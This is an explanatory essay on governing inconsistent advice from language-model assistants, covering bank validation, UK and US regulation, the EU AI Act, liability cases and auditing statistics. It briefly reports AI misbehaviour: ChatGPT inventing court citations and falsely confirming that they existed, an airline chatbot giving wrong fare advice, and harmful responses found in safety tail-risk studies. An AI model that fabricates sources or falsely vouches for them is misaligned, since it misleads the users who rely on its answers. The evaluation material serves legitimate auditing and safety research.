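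Two of its points apply to inconsistent advice. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model checks to a system's "non-determinism" and its reliance on continuously updated models. They may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the collections assistant, average performance might be the share of answers that meet the bank's standard, and a rare event might be an answer that tells someone to stop paying a mortgage.

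Two pieces in American Banker disagree about what the April exclusion meant. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the exclusion left bankers to sort out many concerns for themselves, especially about agentic AI. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* replies that the technology was changing too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks still had to govern it.

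The second reading better fits what examiners did next. By June they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that their examiners may use. A bank without an inventory could therefore struggle to answer an examiner, even though SR 26-2 did not call for a list of its chatbots.

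### What organisations do

Most organisations that give advice are not banks, and many have no regulator's template to copy. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including banking, defence, insurance and government. Their study was about AI in software engineering, which makes it indirect evidence about advice. They chose participants for variety, so the answers show the range of practices but not how common each one is.

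Governance varied most by sector. A retail bank required a human in the loop for every AI system. Organisations without an outside regulator had to invent their own rules, often after staff had started using the tools. At one government digital service, about 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while the organisation was still writing its policies.

Many participants wanted repeatable behaviour. A defence architect warned that people would stop using a system if they asked the same question twice and "something completely different happens". He could accept changes in wording as long as the facts were present and correct. He also found that customers struggled to define an acceptable failure rate, even when they agreed that no system would be right every time.

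*Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compares the published policies of 10 European news organisations and 11 universities, sorting their contents into suggested uses, restrictions, warnings and rules. Many of the policies dealt with disclosing AI use, training staff to understand the technology, and the environmental impact of AI. One category the paper identifies is human oversight, meaning that a person should critically review what the model produces.

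The comparison covers what the policies contain, not whether staff follow them. It also leaves out organisations that publish nothing. Kaffee and colleagues excluded 17 universities from their sample because they could find no public guidelines, although some may have had internal ones. A rule that a person must review the output is far less specific than an approval process, because it does not settle who reviews, for how long, or what happens when the reviewer objects.

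A hospital group's process can be closer to the banks' approach. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes one at Stanford Health Care. Before deploying an AI tool, the data science team reviews its ethics, simulates its usefulness, projects its costs, checks that it will work with existing systems and plans how to monitor it. Two of the six tools assessed had moved on to planning and implementation.

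The simulation covers the model's accuracy, what staff are supposed to do with an output, and whether they have the capacity to do it, because the Stanford team reasoned that the benefit depends on all three. The bank's validators could do the same for referrals. If the assistant would refer 300 customers a day to advisers who can see 100, the limits that made it look safe would leave 200 people waiting.

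### Objections to internal policies

Staff can ignore a policy without their employer finding out. Kaffee and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could reliably detect undisclosed AI text. A rule requiring advisers to declare chatbot use therefore depends largely on their honesty.

Controls built into a system depend less on staff remembering and following rules. The government digital service with 94% daily use masked personal data before any text reached the model, so staff did not have to remember to remove names. A bank could block its assistant from answering pension questions, instead of asking advisers not to rely on those answers. An organisation can build in such controls only for tools it runs or pays for.

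Employees can get around a ban on general chatbots by using personal accounts. The organisation then has no record of the prompt and may have lost control of a client's data. At the retail bank in the interview study, a manager described "shadow IT", in which staff copied AI-generated content into their work with no trace of its source. Unrecorded use therefore happens even at a bank with a strict policy, though the manager's account doesn't show that a ban caused it.

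Offering staff an approved tool with logging should reduce the temptation to use unapproved ones, though some will still prefer a better model at home. The objection that staff will secretly evade a ban is much weaker when the ban concerns a service to the public, because no one can add an assistant to the bank's app unnoticed, the way an adviser can consult a chatbot.

A more serious problem arises when the people who approve a tool are rewarded for launching it. The head of collections may have promised savings, and a validator who reports to her may hesitate to delay them. New York City's technology office measured the accuracy of its own chatbot, and the city's auditors later disputed the office's method. SR 11-7 suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. SR 26-2 drops that suggestion but still mentions conflicts between the incentives of developers and validators.

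The people who build a system usually understand it best, and a small charity cannot afford a separate validation department. The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This is more convincing for a credit model than for advice, because anyone can recalculate a default rate, so a biased validator has little room to improve it. With advice, reviewers have to judge whether an incomplete answer about a pension counts as a serious error, and slight leniency on a few dozen answers could turn a failure into a pass. A charity could reduce the problem cheaply by exchanging reviewers with another charity and agreeing the marking standard before anyone sees the results.

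### Conditions that inconsistency calls for

A language model's advice can vary even when nobody has changed anything, so a policy for approving its use needs conditions that an ordinary software policy would not include.

The bank should approve a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one, and record when the developer plans to retire it. The approval should also cover the settings, the standing instructions and the documents the assistant searches. If the service can pass a refused question to another model, the bank needs to test that model too or turn the feature off.

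The bank should log the complete prompt, including any retrieved passages, along with the model's name, the settings, the time and the answer. Without the prompt, an investigator could not tell whether a customer received bad advice because of random variation or because she described her debts differently. Customers in arrears may mention illness or divorce, so the bank also has to restrict access to the logs and set a date for deleting them. After a complaint, staff should run the logged prompt many times, while the same version of the model is still available, to estimate how often it gives the answer that the customer saw.

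After every change, the bank should repeat its tests and count separately the answers that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. On 200 questions, accuracy could stay at 90% even if 12 answers were corrected and 12 others became wrong. Because some answers change by chance, the bank should run each question several times before and after the change and compare the share of correct answers. It should test a new model on the full set of questions, but after correcting a paragraph about late fees, it could test the questions about fees and a random sample of the rest. It should also retest regularly even when it has changed nothing, because the developer may have changed the model.

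Finally, the approval should state how much disagreement between runs the bank will tolerate. If the bank sends a question ten times and gets two different recommendations, the share of pairs that disagree rises quickly:

| Runs with the less common advice | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 20% |
| 2 of 10 | 36% |
| 3 of 10 | 47% |
| 5 of 10 | 56% |

An average limit alone would be too weak. A limit of 5% over 100 questions would allow ten questions on which two customers get opposite advice half the time, provided the other 90 never vary. The bank could add a limit for each question, such as no more than one dissenting run in ten, and allow none where wrong advice could lead someone to lose their home. Even then, advice that appears 10% of the time would be missed in about 35% of ten-run tests (0.9¹⁰). The bank also needs a separate limit on errors, because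 a consistently wrong system, such as the invented Alder, would pass every test of disagreement.

Before the validators report, the committee should set these limits and decide what happens if the assistant exceeds them, such as sending the topic to an adviser. If the head of collections later asks to raise a limit from 5% to 10% because the new model cannot meet it, someone who is not responsible for her savings target should decide.

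## External regulation and liability

A bank's committee can decide how much inconsistency to tolerate in an AI assistant, but not whether the assistant is legal or who must compensate a customer who follows bad advice. External rules can forbid a use, require authorisation for it, impose a duty concerning results, hold a named person accountable, or require compensation after harm occurs. Most of these rules are older than language models, and hardly any mention systems that give different answers to the same question.

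### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let an AI system make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The system may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

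Under this kind of rule, a company could not legally offer a chatbot as therapy in Illinois even if the chatbot had outperformed every therapist in a trial. The Act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it applies most clearly to companies that call their product a therapist. But someone who describes panic attacks to a general chatbot may get much the same advice as from one of these products.

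Other states regulate how companies describe their products. A 2025 Nevada law bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental or behavioural healthcare. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A deployer could comply with the California law by removing the word "doctor" without changing the system's answers.

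### The UK's regulatory perimeter

Authorisation rules allow only approved firms to carry out an activity. In UK finance, the regulatory perimeter separates activities that need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) from those that don't. Mills's review for the FCA explains that a firm comes inside the perimeter if it carries out a specified activity, for a specified type of product, "by way of business". The technology it uses makes no difference. The Treasury defines the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

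Financial advice is regulated when it is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance, which gives information or narrows the options, is generally not regulated. Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", which suggests a course of action to a group of customers with common characteristics. It is meant to help the roughly 91% of consumers who don't get traditional financial advice.

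According to the FCA's perimeter report of March 2026, people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about money are not receiving regulated advice. They therefore cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service or claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. A language model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably falls under FCA regulation.

An authorised firm and a general chatbot could therefore use the same model and give a customer identical pension advice, but only the firm would have to answer to the FCA for it, and only the firm's customer could complain to the ombudsman. Mills notes that consumer law may sometimes give the chatbot's user a remedy. Authorised firms told him that they could not offer support as personal as the chatbots' answers. The difference also discourages companies from adapting and testing a model for pension advice, because doing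 so brings duties that they could avoid by leaving the model general.

### What the Mills Review recommended

Mills published his review on 6 July 2026, after receiving 140 written submissions. He concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Respondents wanted clearer guidance on applying the existing rules to AI, rather than new ones. He made seven recommendations to the FCA:

- secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter;
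- strengthen coordination with other authorities in the UK and abroad;
- monitor the move towards autonomous AI and adapt the rules to it;
- expand the AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI;
- lay the foundations for "agentic finance", in which AI agents act for customers;
- build AI tools for the FCA's own supervision;
- develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage money.

His finding that the framework is sound doesn't apply equally to every rule. He assessed each one as AI moves from helping a person to acting alone. This is a simplified version of part of his assessment:

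| What the AI does | Perimeter | Duty to deliver good outcomes | Senior managers' accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and a person decides | Pressure emerging | Works | Works |
| Prepares an action for approval | Under pressure | Harder to apply | Harder to apply |
| Acts within agreed limits | May no longer fit | Under pressure | Under pressure |

Advice belongs in the first row, where Mills thinks the duties on authorised firms work well but that the regulatory perimeter may leave out some of the services that influence people most.

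Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. The review would examine how people use these models for savings, pensions and debt, and whether the "by way of business" test covers a general tool. The FCA could then change its guidance, recommend a new regulatory perimeter to the government or leave things as they are. Mills also wanted the FCA to seek new powers in the longer term.

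### Do chatbots already give regulated advice?

The lawyer Gareth Fatchett and his colleagues asked several widely available models for specific financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he argued that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", but accepted that there were legal complications.

The wording of UK law provides a good starting point for arguing that some chatbot advice should count as regulated. Under article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, advising an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment is a regulated activity. Suppose a subscriber gives a chatbot her age and savings, and it tells her to sell one named fund and buy another. A human adviser who did this for a fee would need authorisation. The subscriber pays for the chatbot too, and she received the same kind of advice even though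 the chatbot also has other uses.

In reply, the FCA points to the tools' purpose, and its perimeter report describes general-purpose models as not "set up to help consumers with financial advice". A developer could add that it sells access to a general tool and does not advise on investments. When members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA's David Geale, he said that AI companies were outside the perimeter "at the moment", according to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*. But he conceded that the position becomes "blurry" when people use a chatbot for a recommendation.

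The purpose of a business is relevant to whether it gives advice "by way of business", so the FCA's position is reasonable for a chatbot that nobody has adapted or promoted for finance. The position becomes less convincing as a developer adds features for managing money. The FCA's view doesn't bind a court, and a contrary ruling would be serious because carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence.

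The boundary between generic and regulated advice is harder to apply when the same prompt could produce either. Advice to hold 60% of savings in stocks is usually generic because it names no particular investment, while advice to buy a named fund may be regulated. If a tool intended only for guidance named a fund in one run out of 20, it would do so about 5,000 times in 100,000 conversations. A deployer not authorised to give regulated advice would need a filter that reliably blocks named products, because an instruction in the prompt could fail in some runs.

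### The FCA's response

The FCA responded to the review on 19 October, in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu also asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", but set no deadline.

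Disclaimers could correct the common but mistaken belief that AI-generated financial information is regulated. In July the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, and 44% of the younger respondents held this belief. However, a disclaimer doesn't give anyone a right to complain to the ombudsman, and users may give it less weight when the answer sounds confident and personal.

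The FCA published examples of good and poor AI practice for authorised firms but added no requirements. Firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that Rusu criticised tools that served no defined need, excluded vulnerable customers or were claimed to do more than they could.

Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)). This position is more cautious than Mills's recommendation that the FCA seek new powers in the longer term.

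On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Technology companies could come under FCA regulation as their products begin to arrange loans, make payments or invest for customers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A chatbot might therefore fall outside regulation if it only discusses a loan but come under it if it also arranges the loan.

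### When advice software is a medical device

The US regulates medical software in a similar way, according to what it is for. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
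- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition concerns whether the professional can check the recommendation, so a language model could meet it even though nobody can fully explain how it reached its answer. If a tool recommends a blood transfusion and shows the guideline and the patient's haemoglobin result, a doctor can judge whether these support the recommendation without knowing what happened inside the model. The doctor couldn't do this if the tool only answered "transfuse". Showing a source doesn't guarantee a good review, though. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, doctors gave up correct answers after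 seeing citations.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. The 2022 version expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that advises on the inpatient dilemmas described earlier would probably not qualify, because doctors reasonably disagree about those cases.

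Whether a tool built on a general model is exempt therefore depends on who uses it. A hospital could offer its doctors an assistant that cites its sources and meets all four conditions. If the hospital gave patients the same assistant to diagnose their symptoms, the exemption would no longer apply.

A general chatbot may also avoid the device rules through its stated purpose. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although people ask it whether to go to hospital. The FDA can consider advertising and other evidence of what a product is for, so a disclaimer isn't always decisive. But as in UK finance, a specialised tool is more likely to need approval than a general one that answers the same question.

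### Duties about results

Some rules let an organisation choose its own methods but hold it responsible for the results. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The bank in the invented collections assistant example would need evidence that customers in arrears understood the advice and got suitable help. If the validators found serious errors in 11% of pension answers, the bank could hardly use a good overall average to argue that the assistant was suitable for pension questions.

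Mills expects this evidence to become harder to produce as advice becomes more personal. A firm can test whether customers understand a standard leaflet, but a language model may give each customer different text to read. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk argues that firms will need "auditable suitability logic". A fixed rule for matching customers to products would provide this more easily than a model's own explanation of its choice.

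The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets more detailed duties, but only for uses that it classes as high-risk. The list is narrower than the everyday meaning of high-stakes advice:

| Usually high-risk | Not on the list as such |
|---|---|
| Assessing someone's eligibility for a public benefit | Explaining the benefit rules to a claimant |
| Assessing someone's creditworthiness | Suggesting how much to invest in stocks |
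| Helping a judge research and apply the law | Telling a tenant whether a notice is valid |
| Triage of emergency patients | General information about an illness |

Medical software can also be high-risk under the EU AI Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt, for example if it performs a narrow procedural task. The Act mainly targets systems that help institutions make decisions about people. A tenant who loses a home after following a chatbot's advice may be harmed as badly as one who loses a benefit through an institution's decision, but the chatbot's provider would usually have few duties under the Act beyond telling users that they are talking to an AI.

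The provider of a high-risk system must design it to be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use its output properly. It must also allow effective human oversight, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A manager who gave one reviewer 90 drafts a day would struggle to show that the reviewer had adequate support.

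The Act as passed applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A deployer should check the amended text in the EU's Official Journal before planning around either set of dates.

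### Someone to hold accountable

A duty on a company may have little effect on the people who run it. The UK's Senior Managers Regime therefore makes named individuals at financial firms responsible for particular areas. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area.

If the senior manager responsible for collections approved the assistant, the FCA could ask what she knew about its errors and what she did about them. Her main evidence would be the validators' report, the limits on the assistant's use and the record of incidents. She would not have to explain every answer. Mills found that firms supported the regime but wanted guidance on what counts as reasonable steps for more autonomous AI. He warned that a model's opacity and changes over time could make it harder to identify who was responsible for an outcome.

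Lawyers are already personally accountable for what they file in court. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered yes. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 because they had not checked the citations and had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

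England's High Court dealt with two similar cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, the client had done the research with AI, his solicitor had relied on it, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who file such material could face sanctions ranging from a public reprimand to referral to the police. It also called for practical measures from the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers, which puts some responsibility on those who set the workload as well as on the junior lawyer whose name is on the document.

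The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A tool's good record can therefore justify lighter checks, but only for the kind of task the record covers, since a model that summarises contracts well may still cite cases that don't exist.

### Duties to give reasons

Some decisions also require an explanation. Under the US regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give, or offer to give, its main reasons in specific terms. The simple credit score described earlier makes this easy, because the lender can point to the missed payment.

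A language model that refused a loan application would produce a specific reason, but it might not be the real one. A lender that copied it into a refusal letter could be giving the applicant false information. It would be safer to let a fixed formula make the decision and use the language model only to explain the result in plain words.

EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision with significant legal or similar effects on the output of certain high-risk systems. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements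 of the decision.

Under this right, the benefit claimant described earlier could at least learn that the official had relied on a model. But the official could fully explain the human procedure and still not know what in the input had led to the model's answer.

These duties mostly apply to decisions, not advice. A tenant who follows a chatbot's wrong advice has made the decision alone, and usually has no legal right to learn why the chatbot gave that advice.

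### Who pays afterwards

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned incorrect advice from an airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a page linked from that answer, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but the airline refused it.

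British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A claimant can sometimes prove that a chatbot's answer was wrong without knowing how the chatbot works. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, but Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the airline's own policy showed that it was wrong. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a case about a contested medical judgement would be much harder because the parties would first have to establish the right answer.

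Liability may also have little effect on a deployer when individual losses are small. In the earlier debt charity example, the unreviewed tool caused 1,000 people to lose £2,000 each. Many of them would never learn the advice was wrong, and others would find £2,000 too little to justify a court case. If one in 50 claimed and won, the charity would pay £40,000 for £2 million of harm.

Public authorities can sue over harm spread across many people. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, by Tech Policy Press, reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The allegations, which are unproven, include dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with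 the states.

In an earlier federal case, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that the commission finalized in 2025. A deployer therefore needs evidence that its tool performs as well as a professional before advertising that it does.

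### Insurance

An organisation can normally insure against some of these claims, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for some professional and management policies. A deployer whose policy contains such an exclusion would have to pay for an excluded claim itself, which could ruin a small charity.

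In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a specialist policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London to cover losses caused by underperforming AI tools. According to the Financial Times, the policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such cover depends on measuring how the system usually behaves, which most legal rules don't require. But if a chatbot had been only 85% accurate from the start, its customers' losses might not be covered, because its performance would not have declined.

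### Do any rules address inconsistency?

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring consistent answers. A high-risk system must "perform consistently" in its accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". The first requirement concerns steady performance rather than identical answers, so the invented system Birch might meet it by giving the right advice in 80% of runs every month. The second could cover contradictory answers, but the Act sets no limit on how often they may occur.

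The US bank examiners' framework of November 2026 mentions "non-determinism" but creates no enforceable standards. Most other rules address inconsistency only when it causes another problem, such as a wrong answer, a poor outcome for customers or discrimination. For instance, a system could breach equality law if its sensitivity to wording regularly led it to give worse advice to people with limited English. Purely random variation would be harder to challenge as discrimination.

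Under English administrative law, even public bodies have no absolute duty to be consistent. In *Gallaher* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that equal treatment is not a separate legal principle, although unequal treatment may be evidence that a decision was irrational. Someone who was refused a benefit because of a random draw might have a good argument that the refusal was irrational, since chance is a poor reason for treating two people differently. If a government chatbot merely gave two people different advice, the argument would be weaker, because the advice was not a decision.

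### Proving what a system usually says

A claimant who has a record of the wrong answer may not need to know how often the system gives it. Moffatt had to prove only one answer. A deployer cannot defeat such a claim by getting correct answers in 49 of 50 runs of the prompt, because the claimant may have received a wrong one.

The assistant's usual answer matters more when the claimant has no record. Suppose a customer remembers the collections assistant telling her to stop paying her mortgage, but has deleted the conversation. The bank runs her question 20 times and never gets that advice. If the assistant gives it in 2% of runs, the chance of not seeing it is 67% in 20 runs (0.98²⁰) and 13% in 100. Seeing the advice once would show that the assistant could give it, but not that the customer received it.

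It also matters when the court decides whether the deployer took reasonable care. A deployer that knew of a 10% error rate on mortgage questions and kept answering them is in a worse position than one that tested carefully and found no errors. The claimant would want the test results, complaints and logs from other customers' conversations. Courts can order a company to produce such records. In November 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. A customer with a £2,000 claim probably couldn't afford an analysis on that scale.

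A new EU product liability directive will make some cases easier to prove. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

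The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. After following bad advice, a patient who was injured might therefore have a claim under it, but a tenant who had to pay court costs would not. The parties may also dispute whether the advice is part of the software or merely information, which is not a product according to the directive's introductory text.

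Rerunning the question is useful only if the deployer has kept full logs and the same version of the model is still available. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. In England, a claimant usually has six years to sue for breach of contract or for a financial loss caused by negligence. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months could face a claim years later with no record of its system's answers, although keeping every conversation for six years would create a privacy risk.

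## What an auditor can conclude from a sample of outputs

An auditor has to estimate how often a system will fail on questions nobody has asked it yet, whereas a claimant may need to prove only one wrong answer. The auditor can't test every possible question. If a customer writes 50 words and has 1,000 plausible choices for each, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible messages, and the system may answer each one in several ways.

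A random sample avoids this problem because only the messages that customers actually send matter. Suppose an auditor picks 300 questions at random from the log of the bank's collections assistant, the invented example from earlier. The auditor sends each question to the assistant once, and debt specialists mark the answers. Every logged question had the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is a fair estimate of the share across the log. One run per question is enough because each run is a random draw from the answers the assistant might give. With 300 questions, the estimate is about as precise for a log of a million conversations as for one of 20,000.

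### The rule of three

Suppose all 300 answers pass. The failure rate may still be above zero. If it is p, one answer passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

    (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
    n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
    p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

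With 300 clean tests, the auditor can therefore report a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean result would occur at most about one time in 20. Failures raise the number of tests needed:

| Failures found | Tests for "below 1%" | Tests for "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

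Even a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a year if the system handles a million conversations. The total also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure. The open-weight model GPT-OSS gave incoherent answers 6.10% of the time, so counting these as failures would add about 61,000 per million queries.

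A result with no failures is much weaker evidence when the auditor wants to distinguish between two low failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the effect of finding no failures in 520 prompts, the size of a common safety benchmark. Someone who had thought failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should then give the higher rate a probability of only 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the higher rate would still have a probability of 44%. For the rarest and most catastrophic harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

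### Repeated runs are not new cases

Auditors often write their own test cases, known as vignettes, and run each one several times. Runs of the same vignette tend to pass or fail together, so running 100 vignettes ten times each does not give an auditor 1,000 independent tests. Even if all 1,000 answers pass, the auditor can't use the rule of three, which assumes independence, to put a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

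The within-vignette correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if two runs of one vignette are no more alike than runs of different vignettes, and 1 if all runs of a vignette have the same result. For m runs per vignette, the design effect is the factor by which the correlation reduces the effective number of tests:

    design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5
    effective tests = 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182

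With 182 effective tests, the bound is about 1.6%, five times the apparent figure. Adding runs soon stops helping, because the number of effective tests cannot exceed the number of vignettes divided by the correlation ρ. The stress-testing study collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. If the correlation was also 0.5 there, they were equivalent to about 178 independent tests, slightly fewer than the 182 from the 1,000 answers above.

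An auditor who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation, because every answer had the same result. The cautious solution is to count each vignette once, so that 100 vignettes give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, whatever the correlation.

Repeated runs are the right way to measure how the answers to one prompt vary. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) gives a formula for this. With two possible answers, 100 runs are enough to estimate the share of each to within about 15 percentage points at 95% confidence. The runs must be independent, so the auditor has to allow for the model version changing partway through or the service resending a stored answer.

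### More cases or more runs

If questions come free from a log, the auditor should usually test as many as possible and run each once. Vignettes cost money to write, which can make a few repeats worthwhile. Suppose each vignette costs £40 to write, including agreement on the right answer, and each answer costs £4 to mark. With £10,000 and a correlation of 0.5, the auditor could choose between these designs:

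| Runs per vignette | Vignettes | Answers marked | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | 227 | 227 |
| 3 | 192 | 576 | 288 |
| 10 | 125 | 1,250 | 227 |

The best number of runs is about √[(40/4) × (1 − ρ)/ρ], or 3.2 here. It rises as vignettes get more expensive or the correlation falls.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) also recommends at least three runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority result of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it on 95%. But agreement with the majority is a poor test for an auditor looking for rare harm, because a vignette that produces dangerous advice in one run out of 20 still has a safe majority result.

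In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that a few runs can miss many of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to several small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, and at least once to 74.0% when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

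Rewording a request could change the risk even more. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. The worst of 25 rewordings raised the chance to 19%. An auditor limited to ten answers per vignette will therefore often learn more by using ten wordings than by repeating one wording ten times, although the ten results will still be correlated.

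### Testing severe cases more heavily

Suppose 5% of questions to the collections assistant come from customers who could lose their homes. A simple random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 50 of these. If the assistant answered all 50 safely, the bound for this group would still be 6%, far too high for such a serious harm. The auditor could lower it to 0.6% by testing 500 of these questions and 500 others.

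The auditor then has to reweight the results to get an overall failure rate. If 10 of the 500 severe cases fail (2%) and 5 of the 500 others do (1%), the raw total is 15 failures in 1,000, or 1.5%. But severe cases make up only 5% of real questions, so the overall rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.05%. This design makes the estimate for ordinary questions less precise.

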